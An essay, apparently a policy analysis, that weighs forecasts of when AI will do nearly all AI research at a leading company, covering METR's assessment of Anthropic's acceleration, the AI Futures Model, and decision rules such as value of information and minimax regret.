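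LEAP's median expert in spring 2026 gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 2028. Even the slower trend, extended from the Mythos measurement, reaches eight hours in early 2027, so the median expert's forecast implied that the trend would break. The panel's medians for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours, and METR's Mythos result fell in that range before the survey closed. In an earlier wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 33% accuracy on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030, and an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after that survey closed. The model solved five of fifteen problems, so the exact percentage means little, but the panel's forecasts of the next few years have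 been too low often enough that its longer-term forecasts deserve some suspicion.

### The AI Futures Model

Many people expect rapid progress because AI may speed up AI research, which a straight-line extrapolation leaves out. The AI Futures Model is an attempt to include this effect. It starts with METR's trend and a guess at the time horizon that would correspond to an *Automated Coder*, an AI that could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. It then adjusts the trend in three ways. Limits on chips, investment, energy and recruitment could slow it down, while AI's own help with research could speed it up. The third adjustment is needed because of how time horizons are defined. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so a trend that reaches that point must eventually curve upwards.

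After the Automated Coder, the model tracks *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding helps a company build experiments faster, but the company still has to wait for computers to run them, and taste determines how much it learns from each one. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing human researchers, and the model estimates how long AI takes to reach superintelligence.

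Whether that last stage takes months or decades depends on how much more productive research becomes as AI's taste improves, and how much more research each further improvement needs as the easy ideas run out. Suppose that doubling AI's ability makes research three times as productive, and that the next doubling needs twice as much research. The next doubling then takes two thirds as long as the one before it. If the first takes a year, all the later ones together take only two more years (2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 and so on), though some physical limit would eventually stop the process. If the next doubling needs four times as much research, it takes a third longer than the last, and progress slows unless the company adds computing power. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which case applies. In the model's simulations, AI sometimes moves from one milestone to the next in months,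 and sometimes the self-improvement stalls until more computers arrive.

The program runs many simulations with different values for its inputs and counts how often each date comes up. The AI Futures Project says that only some of these values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Its forecasters also adjust the result. With Eli Lifland's inputs in December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 for full coding automation. Lifland moved that to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, and ended with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance only by 2085. Kokotajlo, who found the model's dates later than his intuition suggested, mostly deferred to it but gave some weight to his sense that the Automated Coder was less than five years away. The published probabilities are therefore informed opinions that started from a calculation.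 The calculation itself can also shift by years, since improvements to the model, rather than new evidence, accounted for most of a three-to-five-year delay in its date for full coding automation.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a simpler version of the AI Futures Model with only eight inputs. METR's February 2026 summary of it estimates that AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. That date is similar to the larger model's, which is mildly reassuring because it shows that the result doesn't depend on the larger model's many details. But Kwa started from that model, so his version can't confirm its basic assumptions. Three forecasts that all build on METR's time horizons provide closer to one forecast's worth of evidence than three.

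### Measuring the speed-up inside a company

Models like these need a figure for *AI R&D acceleration*, meaning how many times faster AI improves because developers use AI to build it. Until 2026 forecasters mostly had to guess. METR had run randomised trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the results had become unreliable, partly because developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

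Counts of code give a higher but vaguer figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI tools became useful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026) argued that, if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than double each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output may not double the rate at which a company improves its AI, because the researchers may all be waiting for the same computers.

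From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

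The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. An earlier Anthropic document put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the figure rose because it now includes new models that Anthropic has not released. Outsiders who look only at public models are therefore likely to see less of the acceleration.

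Causes other than AI could double the pace of progress, so a doubled pace does not by itself show an AI R&D acceleration of two. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the current speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI use alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's wider range. METR calls its 80% estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

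One of those causes may be a change in how companies train AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress, and three showed a clear speed-up since 2023. Two trends fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one two to three times as steep for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method could produce that pattern even if AI had done none of the research.

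The result also depends on what METR counted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

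METR lists further reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks whose answers a computer can check, and progress on those may be faster than progress on vaguer work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and further automation could push them higher. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

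The employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, they reported being about twelve times as productive with the best internal model, double their estimate from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and the gap between twelve and two shows that an individual's sense of speed is a poor measure of a company's speed.

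Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Its staff disagreed among themselves about what the data meant, though most who worked on the assessment came to accept the estimate of about two. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found what they were looking for. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that develops its own successors.)

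Anthropic's interests are harder to judge. It invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of fast progress might please investors. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

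The date when AI research is automated depends on both the pace of progress and how much progress is still needed. If automation was ten years away at the old pace, it is 7.7 years away at 1.3 times that pace, five years at twice the pace and 3.3 years at three times. These estimates are too long if the pace keeps increasing. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do almost all of it by the end of that year. That projection goes far beyond what the data cover, because METR measured one company over one year, and its interviewees described AI as an assistant to human researchers and not yet as a replacement.

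### From the evidence to a range

Combining the sources requires a single milestone and date. The milestone used here is AI doing nearly all of the AI research at some leading company, and the date is the end of 2031, five years from now. This milestone is the research half of rapid progress as defined at the start. The probability of the other half, AI doing most work at a computer, would be lower because other employers would also have to adopt the technology.

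Answers from LEAP's expert panel imply about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. Spread evenly from spring 2026, that is about 1.5 percentage points a year, or 8% by the end of 2031. But LEAP's definition requires AI to beat professionals in every office occupation at a reasonable price, and AI will probably manage AI research earlier. If it does so four years earlier, the chance that it manages AI research by the end of 2031 equals the panel's chance of AGI by the end of 2035, which is 14%. The four-year gap is a guess. With no gap the figure would be 8%, and with an eight-year gap it would be 20%.

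In December 2025, Lifland's model gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032, a rise of about 8 points a year. Research also requires research taste. If automating that takes two more years, the chance of having both by the end of 2031 is the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2029, which is 30%. Kwa's model, which puts 99% automation at about 2032, implies a higher figure, a little under 50%.

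Lifland's forecast came before METR's assessment and already assumed some acceleration. Suppose it assumed a speedup of 1.3 times, the most that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. If METR's low figure of 1.3 is right, the probability stays at 30%. If the true figure is 2, progress is about one and a half times as fast as the forecast assumed, so the six years from December 2025 to the end of 2031 contain a little over nine years of expected progress. Lifland's curve, again with two years taken off for research taste, then gives about 50%. If the figure is 3, the same method gives only about 60%, because his forecast puts a lot of probability on very late dates.

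The AI Futures Project's most recent forecast, from November, is that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A forecaster who accepts this might put the probability that it arrives by the end of 2031 at 80%. Like the project's own dates, that figure leaves out deliberate delays. A government could impose one, or a war could interrupt the supply of chips. If there is a 15% chance that such an event delays the milestone past 2031, the probability falls to 68% (0.8 × 0.85).

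| Evidence | What it dates | Chance that AI does nearly all AI research at some company by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI in every office occupation | 14% |
| Lifland's forecast, December 2025 | Automated Coder | 30% |
| The same, if Anthropic's pace has doubled | Automated Coder | 50% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 68% |

The combined probability is 22% if the panel and Lifland's original forecast get equal weight. It is about 63% if the panel gets a tenth of the weight and the AI Futures Project's November view gets the rest, and 41% if the panel gets a quarter and the forecast that takes account of METR's central estimate gets three quarters. A fair summary is between 20% and 65%, with no strong reason to prefer the middle.

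These limits show how far apart two people can be after reading the same evidence and doing the arithmetic correctly. They are not the ends of an 80% interval. Most of the gap comes from how much they trust the panel, whose short-term forecasts have been too low, relative to a small group of forecasters whose models rely on guesses. Better measurement would only partly narrow the gap. Even if everyone accepted that Anthropic's pace had exactly doubled, a person who split the weight evenly between the panel and Lifland's adjusted forecast would be at 32%, and a person who gave the panel a tenth of the weight would be at 46%.

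Every one of these versions gives a probability above the 4% needed for the government testing team in the earlier example. The long halt to data centre construction needed 60%, and only the version that gives nine tenths of its weight to the AI Futures Project exceeds that. It does so by three percentage points, and the 15% allowance for delays lowered the probability by more than that.

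## Testing how far the probability can be trusted

Estimates of the probability range from 20% to 65%, mostly because people differ in how much they trust a few sources. Before relying on any one figure, a decision-maker can check how earlier forecasts turned out, how often the forecasters change their minds, how likely their model is to be wrong, and how much the forecasters have learned from one another.

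### How earlier forecasts turned out

Long-range forecasts of AI have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, which found experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Most early predictions were informal guesses about vague targets, so the poor record is a better reason to distrust credentials than measured trends.

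In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the AI Futures Project argues that one old method, comparing computers with the brain, has done surprisingly well. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both used it to predict AGI in the late 2020s. Hans Moravec used it too, but in 1988 he predicted 2010, and in 1999 he changed that to 2040. Any large set of old forecasts will include a few that now look good, so this is weak evidence for the method.

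People can't score a forecast of AGI yet, but they can score shorter-term AI forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how well 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the survey mainly measures the accuracy of people who already expected rapid progress.

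| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 81% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 73% |
| Extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
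| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents predicted test scores fairly well and effects on the world badly. Some of their error on revenue came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many of them assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion.

The people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on one-year questions as those who expected them later. Two people can agree about next year's scores but disagree by decades about AGI because they interpret the scores differently. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, as an example. A good record on one-year questions is therefore a reason to trust someone's next one-year forecast, but it does little to support their date for AGI.

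Other records point the same way or are hard to interpret. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament whose answers are now known. Participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it most. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes predictions for the following year and later grades them. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. This 48% hit rate can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident, because they could have raised it by making safer predictions. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. Three of the essay's main predictions were on track, one was wrong, and four were open or too early to grade.

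In the most detailed check on the rapid view, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. It found that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a change the scenario expected after 13 months would come after 20. If that pace continued, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecasters moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

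The 65% depends on several choices. It averages over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Progress on time horizons was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the scenario's pace. The lower figure uses the group's first published graph, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.

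The 65% estimate described 2025 reasonably well but was a poor guide to 2026. By August 2026 the group had raised it to between 70% and 90%. In February the group had judged AI's contribution to research to be behind the scenario, but in November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of it. Their own model had made this look very unlikely. In August, even its most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

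There is also recent evidence of slower progress in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, in which Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or extensions of METR's trend implied. Naam attributes the gap to tests favouring tasks a computer can mark, while real work is messier. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so OpenAI's slower growth and Anthropic's doubled pace could both be real.

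In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If so, forecasts made now will be harder to score than those made for 2025.

### How often the forecasters change their minds

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times since it published AI 2027 in April 2025. The table lists the main changes and the milestone each one applies to.

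| Revised by | Forecaster | Milestone | Change in median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The group's model | Full coding automation | 3 to 5 years later | Changes to the model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI matching top experts | 2028 to December 2030 | Slower progress than the scenario, and the new model |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AI matching top experts | 2031 to January 2035 | Corrections to the old model, then the new one |
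| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 to 2027 | METR's assessment |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 to 2027 | METR's assessment |

The rows cover different milestones, so a reader can't subtract one from another. In ten months, Lifland's forecast for a single milestone, AI that matches top experts, went from an even chance by January 2035 to at least a 35% chance before 2028.

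Sarma and colleagues call revisions such as the move to later dates a healthy sign that forecasters respond to evidence. They add that the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice compared with the general shift from mid-century to the near term. That is true for someone deciding whether to prepare at all, but not for someone whose trade restriction gives a three-year lead.

A sound probability can change a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a milestone will arrive by a fixed date and keeps revising it until the outcome is known. If the probabilities are sound, the squared changes add up to 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, on average. A change of 20 percentage points contributes 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so about five changes of that size would be normal.

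Repeated changes in one direction are more worrying, because a forecaster who can tell that the next revision will be earlier should make it now. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for AGI only moved earlier between 2021 and April 2025, going from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. He seems to have taken in the evidence too slowly over that period. His median then moved later, to 2033 and 2035, before moving earlier again in 2026. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the November revisions, arguing that METR's findings were consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying, so anyone who made a large change because of them had probably misjudged the earlier evidence.

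New measurements are a good reason to revise a forecast, but some of these revisions came from impressions. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one in April 2026 because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months. Lifland doesn't fully remember why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, but he thinks it was partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines.

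A decision-maker can allow for all this by moving the probability as far as the forecasters recently moved theirs and checking whether the decision changes. The government testing team, which needs only a 4% chance of rapid progress, would still be justified after any revision in the table. The long halt to data centre construction, which needs a 60% chance, would have looked unjustified on the group's January forecasts but might look justified on its November ones. If the halt took two years to negotiate, the forecasts could reverse again before it began.

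### When the model itself is wrong

A probability calculated from a model is unreliable if the model is wrong. *Probing the Improbable*, a 2010 paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, explains how to allow for this. One of its examples is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that the risk was minute. The paper points out that the chance of a mistake in such an argument is much larger than the calculated risk, so most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

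Their correction also requires the chance that the model is sound and the probability one would give without it. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rapid progress. Someone thinks the model has a 50% chance of being sound, and would put the chance of rapid progress at 10% without it. The combined probability is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10%, or 35%.

With those two numbers, the model could not justify an action that requires a probability of 60%, because even an output of 100% would give a combined probability of only 55%. If the model gave 90%, the person would have to be about 63% sure that it was sound to reach the 60% threshold. The 10% probability used if the model is unsound needs as much thought as the model's own 60%, because raising it to 30% would lift the combined probability from 35% to 45%. The earlier weighted averages of the expert panel's and the AI Futures Project's forecasts are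 the same kind of calculation, so discounting them again for the same doubts would count those doubts twice.

The correction raises low probabilities as well as lowering high ones. For example, one model gave at most a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR later estimated. Someone who was 70% sure of the model, and thought the speed-up had a 20% chance if the model was wrong, should have put it at about 9% (0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.8%). Only 2.8 of those 8.8 points come from the case where the model is right, so if METR's estimate is right, that person's trust in the model should fall from 70% to about 32%.

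Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping the model and discarding every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This method assumes that the model is correct and that something it gave a low probability happened, but a surprise this large is also a sign that the model is wrong. They looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. They also used simpler methods, which makes their forecast less dependent on the model being right. Extending the recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

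Allowing for unknown errors can make a forecast worse. In 2025 the group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and Lifland chose 2030 in case the model was missing something. In December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate and added a similar delay to the new model's date. By November 2026 he expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. If he is right now, the 2028 and 2030 dates were both too late, and his allowance for error made the forecast worse. Doubt about a model is a reason to widen the range in both directions, but moving the date later needs a separate reason.

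Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that cheaper hardware, rising investment and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power about tenfold a year. They warn that errors in such rates grow so quickly that a median forecast "may not be very informative for decision-making". If the true rate is sixfold, effective computing power will grow about 7,800-fold in five years instead of 100,000-fold, a 13-fold error. But it will reach the 100,000-fold level only 1.4 years late. The warning therefore matters most to someone who needs to know how capable AI will be in a particular year. If AI speeds up its own development, the date at which it reaches a given level also becomes much more sensitive to errors in the rate.

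### Whether the sources are independent

Agreement between forecasters counts for more if they relied on separate evidence. Suppose two people each start at 20% and each arrive at 60% after looking at evidence. If they looked at separate evidence, someone who combined it should be at 90%, since each body of evidence multiplied the odds by six. If they both read the same report, the combined estimate should still be 60%.

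Much of the recent agreement is of the second kind. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's assessment changed the minds of some experts who had thought self-improving AI was further off. These experts' new forecasts add little evidence beyond the assessment itself. Sarma and colleagues warn more generally that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Lifland's recollection of 2024 is a small example.

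Commercial interest is another problem, because a company that expects powerful AI soon finds it easier to raise money and hire. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but its author thought the prediction was unlikely to come true. The author also had to work out what would count as success, and wished Anthropic had predicted some earlier steps as well. Companies can also influence the measurements. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, the mathematics test in Epoch AI's survey, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's score.

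Having a stake in the outcome doesn't make a forecast wrong, and company leaders have recently been closer to the truth than superforecasters. People outside companies can have a stake too. Lifland and colleagues' November post forecasts 2027 and also calls for an industry-wide pause. It is sensible to look for at least one source that would lose nothing if progress turned out to be slow.

Forecasts can also change what happens. Sarma and colleagues describe how Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of computer chips became an industry plan. Companies believed they would fall behind if their chips improved more slowly, so they invested enough to keep pace. A forecast of rapid AI progress may likewise attract the money and researchers that make it come true, or prompt a law that makes it false. If investors are building data centres because they believe the forecasts, their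 spending isn't evidence that the forecasts are right.

RAND's ratings of the common signals, by Sarma and colleagues, describe how consistent and independent each signal is, but they do not measure how well it predicts a date.

| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AI needs computing power, but more of it does not guarantee new abilities |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can spend too much or too little |
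| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and the participants are not a representative group |
| Scaling laws (the regular link between computing power, data and performance) | Medium | A new training method could break the link |
| Specific predicted dates | Low | No track record, and small changes to the inputs move them |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | The disciplines involved disagree |

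RAND's high rating for forecasts moving earlier seems generous, since several of the methods use the same data and their authors read one another's work. The ratings are still useful because they show that the most trusted signals give little information about when a milestone will arrive, so a planner who needs a date has to use the signals RAND trusts least.

### Whether governments should use the number

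Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that some estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are worse than no estimate. They published the essay in 2024 and reposted it in 2026, when they found the estimates no more rigorous. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence, yet policymakers accept similar numbers about AI because a percentage looks like the result of a method.

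Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, but there are no records of anything like extinction caused by AI. Nobody can infer from past animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system. A scientist can estimate the danger from asteroids partly by calculation, because the physics is well understood, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. They think this is too little to support a costly public policy, because a government owes its citizens an explanation when it limits their freedom.

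Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to all forecasting. Narayanan advises LEAP, the panel that supplied the 14% in the earlier estimate, and both he and Kapoor accept that probabilities of extinction may help companies and other private decision-makers. So their argument does not automatically apply to forecasts of the speed of AI progress.

Some of this criticism applies to forecasts of AI progress. The complaint about missing records is much weaker for next year's AI, because forecasters have years of test scores, revenue figures and scored predictions to work from. It is strong for the last step, from high scores to AI doing the research without people, because that has never happened. The complaint about missing theory applies to the AI Futures Model because its theory relies on guesses to fill many of the gaps. The demand for a public explanation applies in full to any forecast.

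People often reply that a decision made without a stated probability still implies one. A government that accepts the estimates of the testing team's cost and benefit but declines to fund it is acting as if the chance of rapid progress were below 4%. The AI Futures Project similarly defends models by arguing that people who don't write down their assumptions still have them, and nobody else can inspect them.

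The reply is correct but shows less than it seems to. Declining an action shows at most that officials put the probability below some threshold, and they may decline for other reasons, such as doubting the action would work. The reply also doesn't answer the point about legitimacy. Someone who privately thinks rapid progress is likely could still believe that a government shouldn't halt construction until it can show the public why.

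Officials can answer much of this objection by publishing the threshold instead of defending a precise forecast. Citizens could then see that the case for the testing team depends very little on the forecasters, while the case for the halt depends on the November forecast of one small group, which relied mainly on METR's assessment of one company.

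## Committing, hedging or waiting

Estimates of the chance that AI will be doing nearly all the research at some leading company by the end of 2031 range from 20% to 65%. A better forecast can change a decision only when the action's break-even probability lies inside that range. Funding the testing team breaks even at 4%, which is below every estimate, so the government should fund it now rather than wait to settle whether the right figure is 30% or 50%. A plan that breaks even at 80% is not worthwhile under any of the estimates, so its backers should drop it or look for a smaller version with a lower threshold.

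Suppose an action costs $30 billion and, if progress is rapid, is certain to prevent a loss of $100 billion. It breaks even when the probability of rapid progress is 30%. Suppose also that the right probability is equally likely to be 20% or 65%, an average of 42.5%. Someone who had to choose today would act, because not acting would lose $42.5 billion on average. If a study could first settle which probability was right, they would act only if it was 65%. They would lose $20 billion on average in the 20% case and pay $30 billion in the 65% case, for an overall average of $25 billion. That is $5 billion less than the cost of acting today, so the study is worth $5 billion. The study would be worth nothing to the backers of the testing team or of the 80% plan, because neither would do anything differently.

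Someone who has to choose today and cannot learn any more needs only the average of the estimates. How widely they vary matters when there is time to learn more, or when the people deciding can't agree how much to trust each estimate.

### What finding out is worth

If the probability of rapid progress is instead 30%, the same action breaks even. Acting costs 30, and not acting loses 100 in three cases out of ten, which also averages 30, so the forecast doesn't favor either choice. Someone who knew the outcome in advance would pay the 30 only if progress was going to be rapid, for an average cost of 9. That knowledge is therefore worth 21, which is the most anyone should pay for research into the question. This *value of information* is greatest at the break-even point. For the same action, it falls to 7 if the probability is 10% and to 3 if it is 90%.

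The value of finding out also falls to zero if the answer comes too late to act on. A law that takes two years to pass and enforce cannot help with a milestone that arrives in January 2030 unless legislators start by January 2028. Much of the best evidence of rapid progress will come from rapid progress itself, so some of it will probably be late. If the answer comes too late in half of the cases where progress is rapid, waiting for it costs 19.5 on average (0.3 × 65), and the value of finding out drops from 21 to 10.5.

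Evidence can also mislead. Suppose a warning sign appears in time in 80% of rapid cases, but also appears in 10% of slow ones. Someone who acts only when they see it loses 15.3 on average, which is 14.7 less than without the sign. That is still 6.3 more than they would lose with perfect knowledge, with 4.2 due to missed warnings and 2.1 to false alarms.

### Paying to keep a choice open

Waiting helps only people who are learning in the meantime and can still act afterwards. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out what waiting is worth when one of the choices is permanent. A landowner who leaves land wild this year can still build on it next year, but can't restore the wilderness after building. If the owner will know more next year, leaving the land wild has an extra value, called the *option value*, that a comparison of average benefits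 leaves out. This is true even if the owner doesn't mind risk.

In the AI example, a government could spend 5 now on drafting a law, training inspectors and rehearsing a procedure, so that it could quickly take the action that costs 30. If it then learned in time whether progress would be rapid, its average cost would be 14 (5 plus 9), against 30 for acting at once or never acting. With the unreliable warning sign, the average would be 20.3, still well below 30. Without the preparation, a government that saw the warning might be unable to respond.

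Delay can remove most of this gain. If late action by the government prevents only half the loss, the average cost is 29 (5 + 0.3 × 80) even with perfect evidence. Preparing is then hardly better than acting immediately, and any doubt about the evidence makes it worse.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that only building was permanent. With AI, the effects of not building may be permanent too. If a government halts data centre construction and later repeals the halt, the builders may have lost their crews and suppliers by then. But a government also cannot recall a dangerous AI model once its developer has put it online for anyone to download. Option value therefore favours whichever choice would be easier to reverse, which isn't always doing nothing.

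### Choosing without an agreed probability

Suppose a ministry can also take a partial measure, such as compulsory security and outside monitoring for AI companies. This measure costs 12 and cuts the loss from 100 to 30. The table compares it with the full action and with doing nothing, using the lowest and highest probabilities from the earlier evidence, which are 14% from the expert panel and 68% from the AI Futures Project's November view.

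| Option | Cost if progress is slow | Cost if progress is rapid | Average cost at 14% | Average cost at 68% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 14 | 68 | 70 |
| Partial measure | 12 | 42 | 16.2 | 32.4 | 12 |
| Full action | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

An official who trusts the panel and minimises the average cost does nothing, while a colleague who trusts the AI Futures Project takes the full action. Neither would choose the partial measure, but it costs the first official only 2.2 more than their preferred option and the second only 2.4 more. If they tossed a coin between their preferred options, the loser's cost would be 16 or 38 higher, depending on who lost.

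*Minimax regret*, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Here that is the partial measure, with a greatest regret of 12. The rule is attractive because it needs no probabilities, but that is also its main fault. It gives a scenario with a one in a thousand chance as much weight as the most likely one, so someone can change the answer by adding a very unlikely scenario.

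*Robust decision making* tests a plan against many combinations of assumptions, whereas most planning starts with a forecast and looks for the best response to it. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method for RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), and its best-known uses are in planning for water supply and climate change. Analysts start with a proposed plan and use a computer to test it under hundreds or thousands of combinations. They look for common features among the combinations in which it does badly, change the plan to cope with those, and test it again. The result is a plan that does reasonably well across most of the assumptions, and a description of the conditions in which it would still do badly.

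At a 40% probability, the partial measure in the table is the best of the three options only if it prevents more than 55% of the loss. The assumed figure is 70%, so it is the best option, but not by a wide margin. The most useful next research might therefore be a test of how well compulsory monitoring works. Another round of forecasting might add less, because if the measure does prevent 70% of the loss, it is the best option at any probability between about 17% and 60%.

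### Resilience, and whether it is enough

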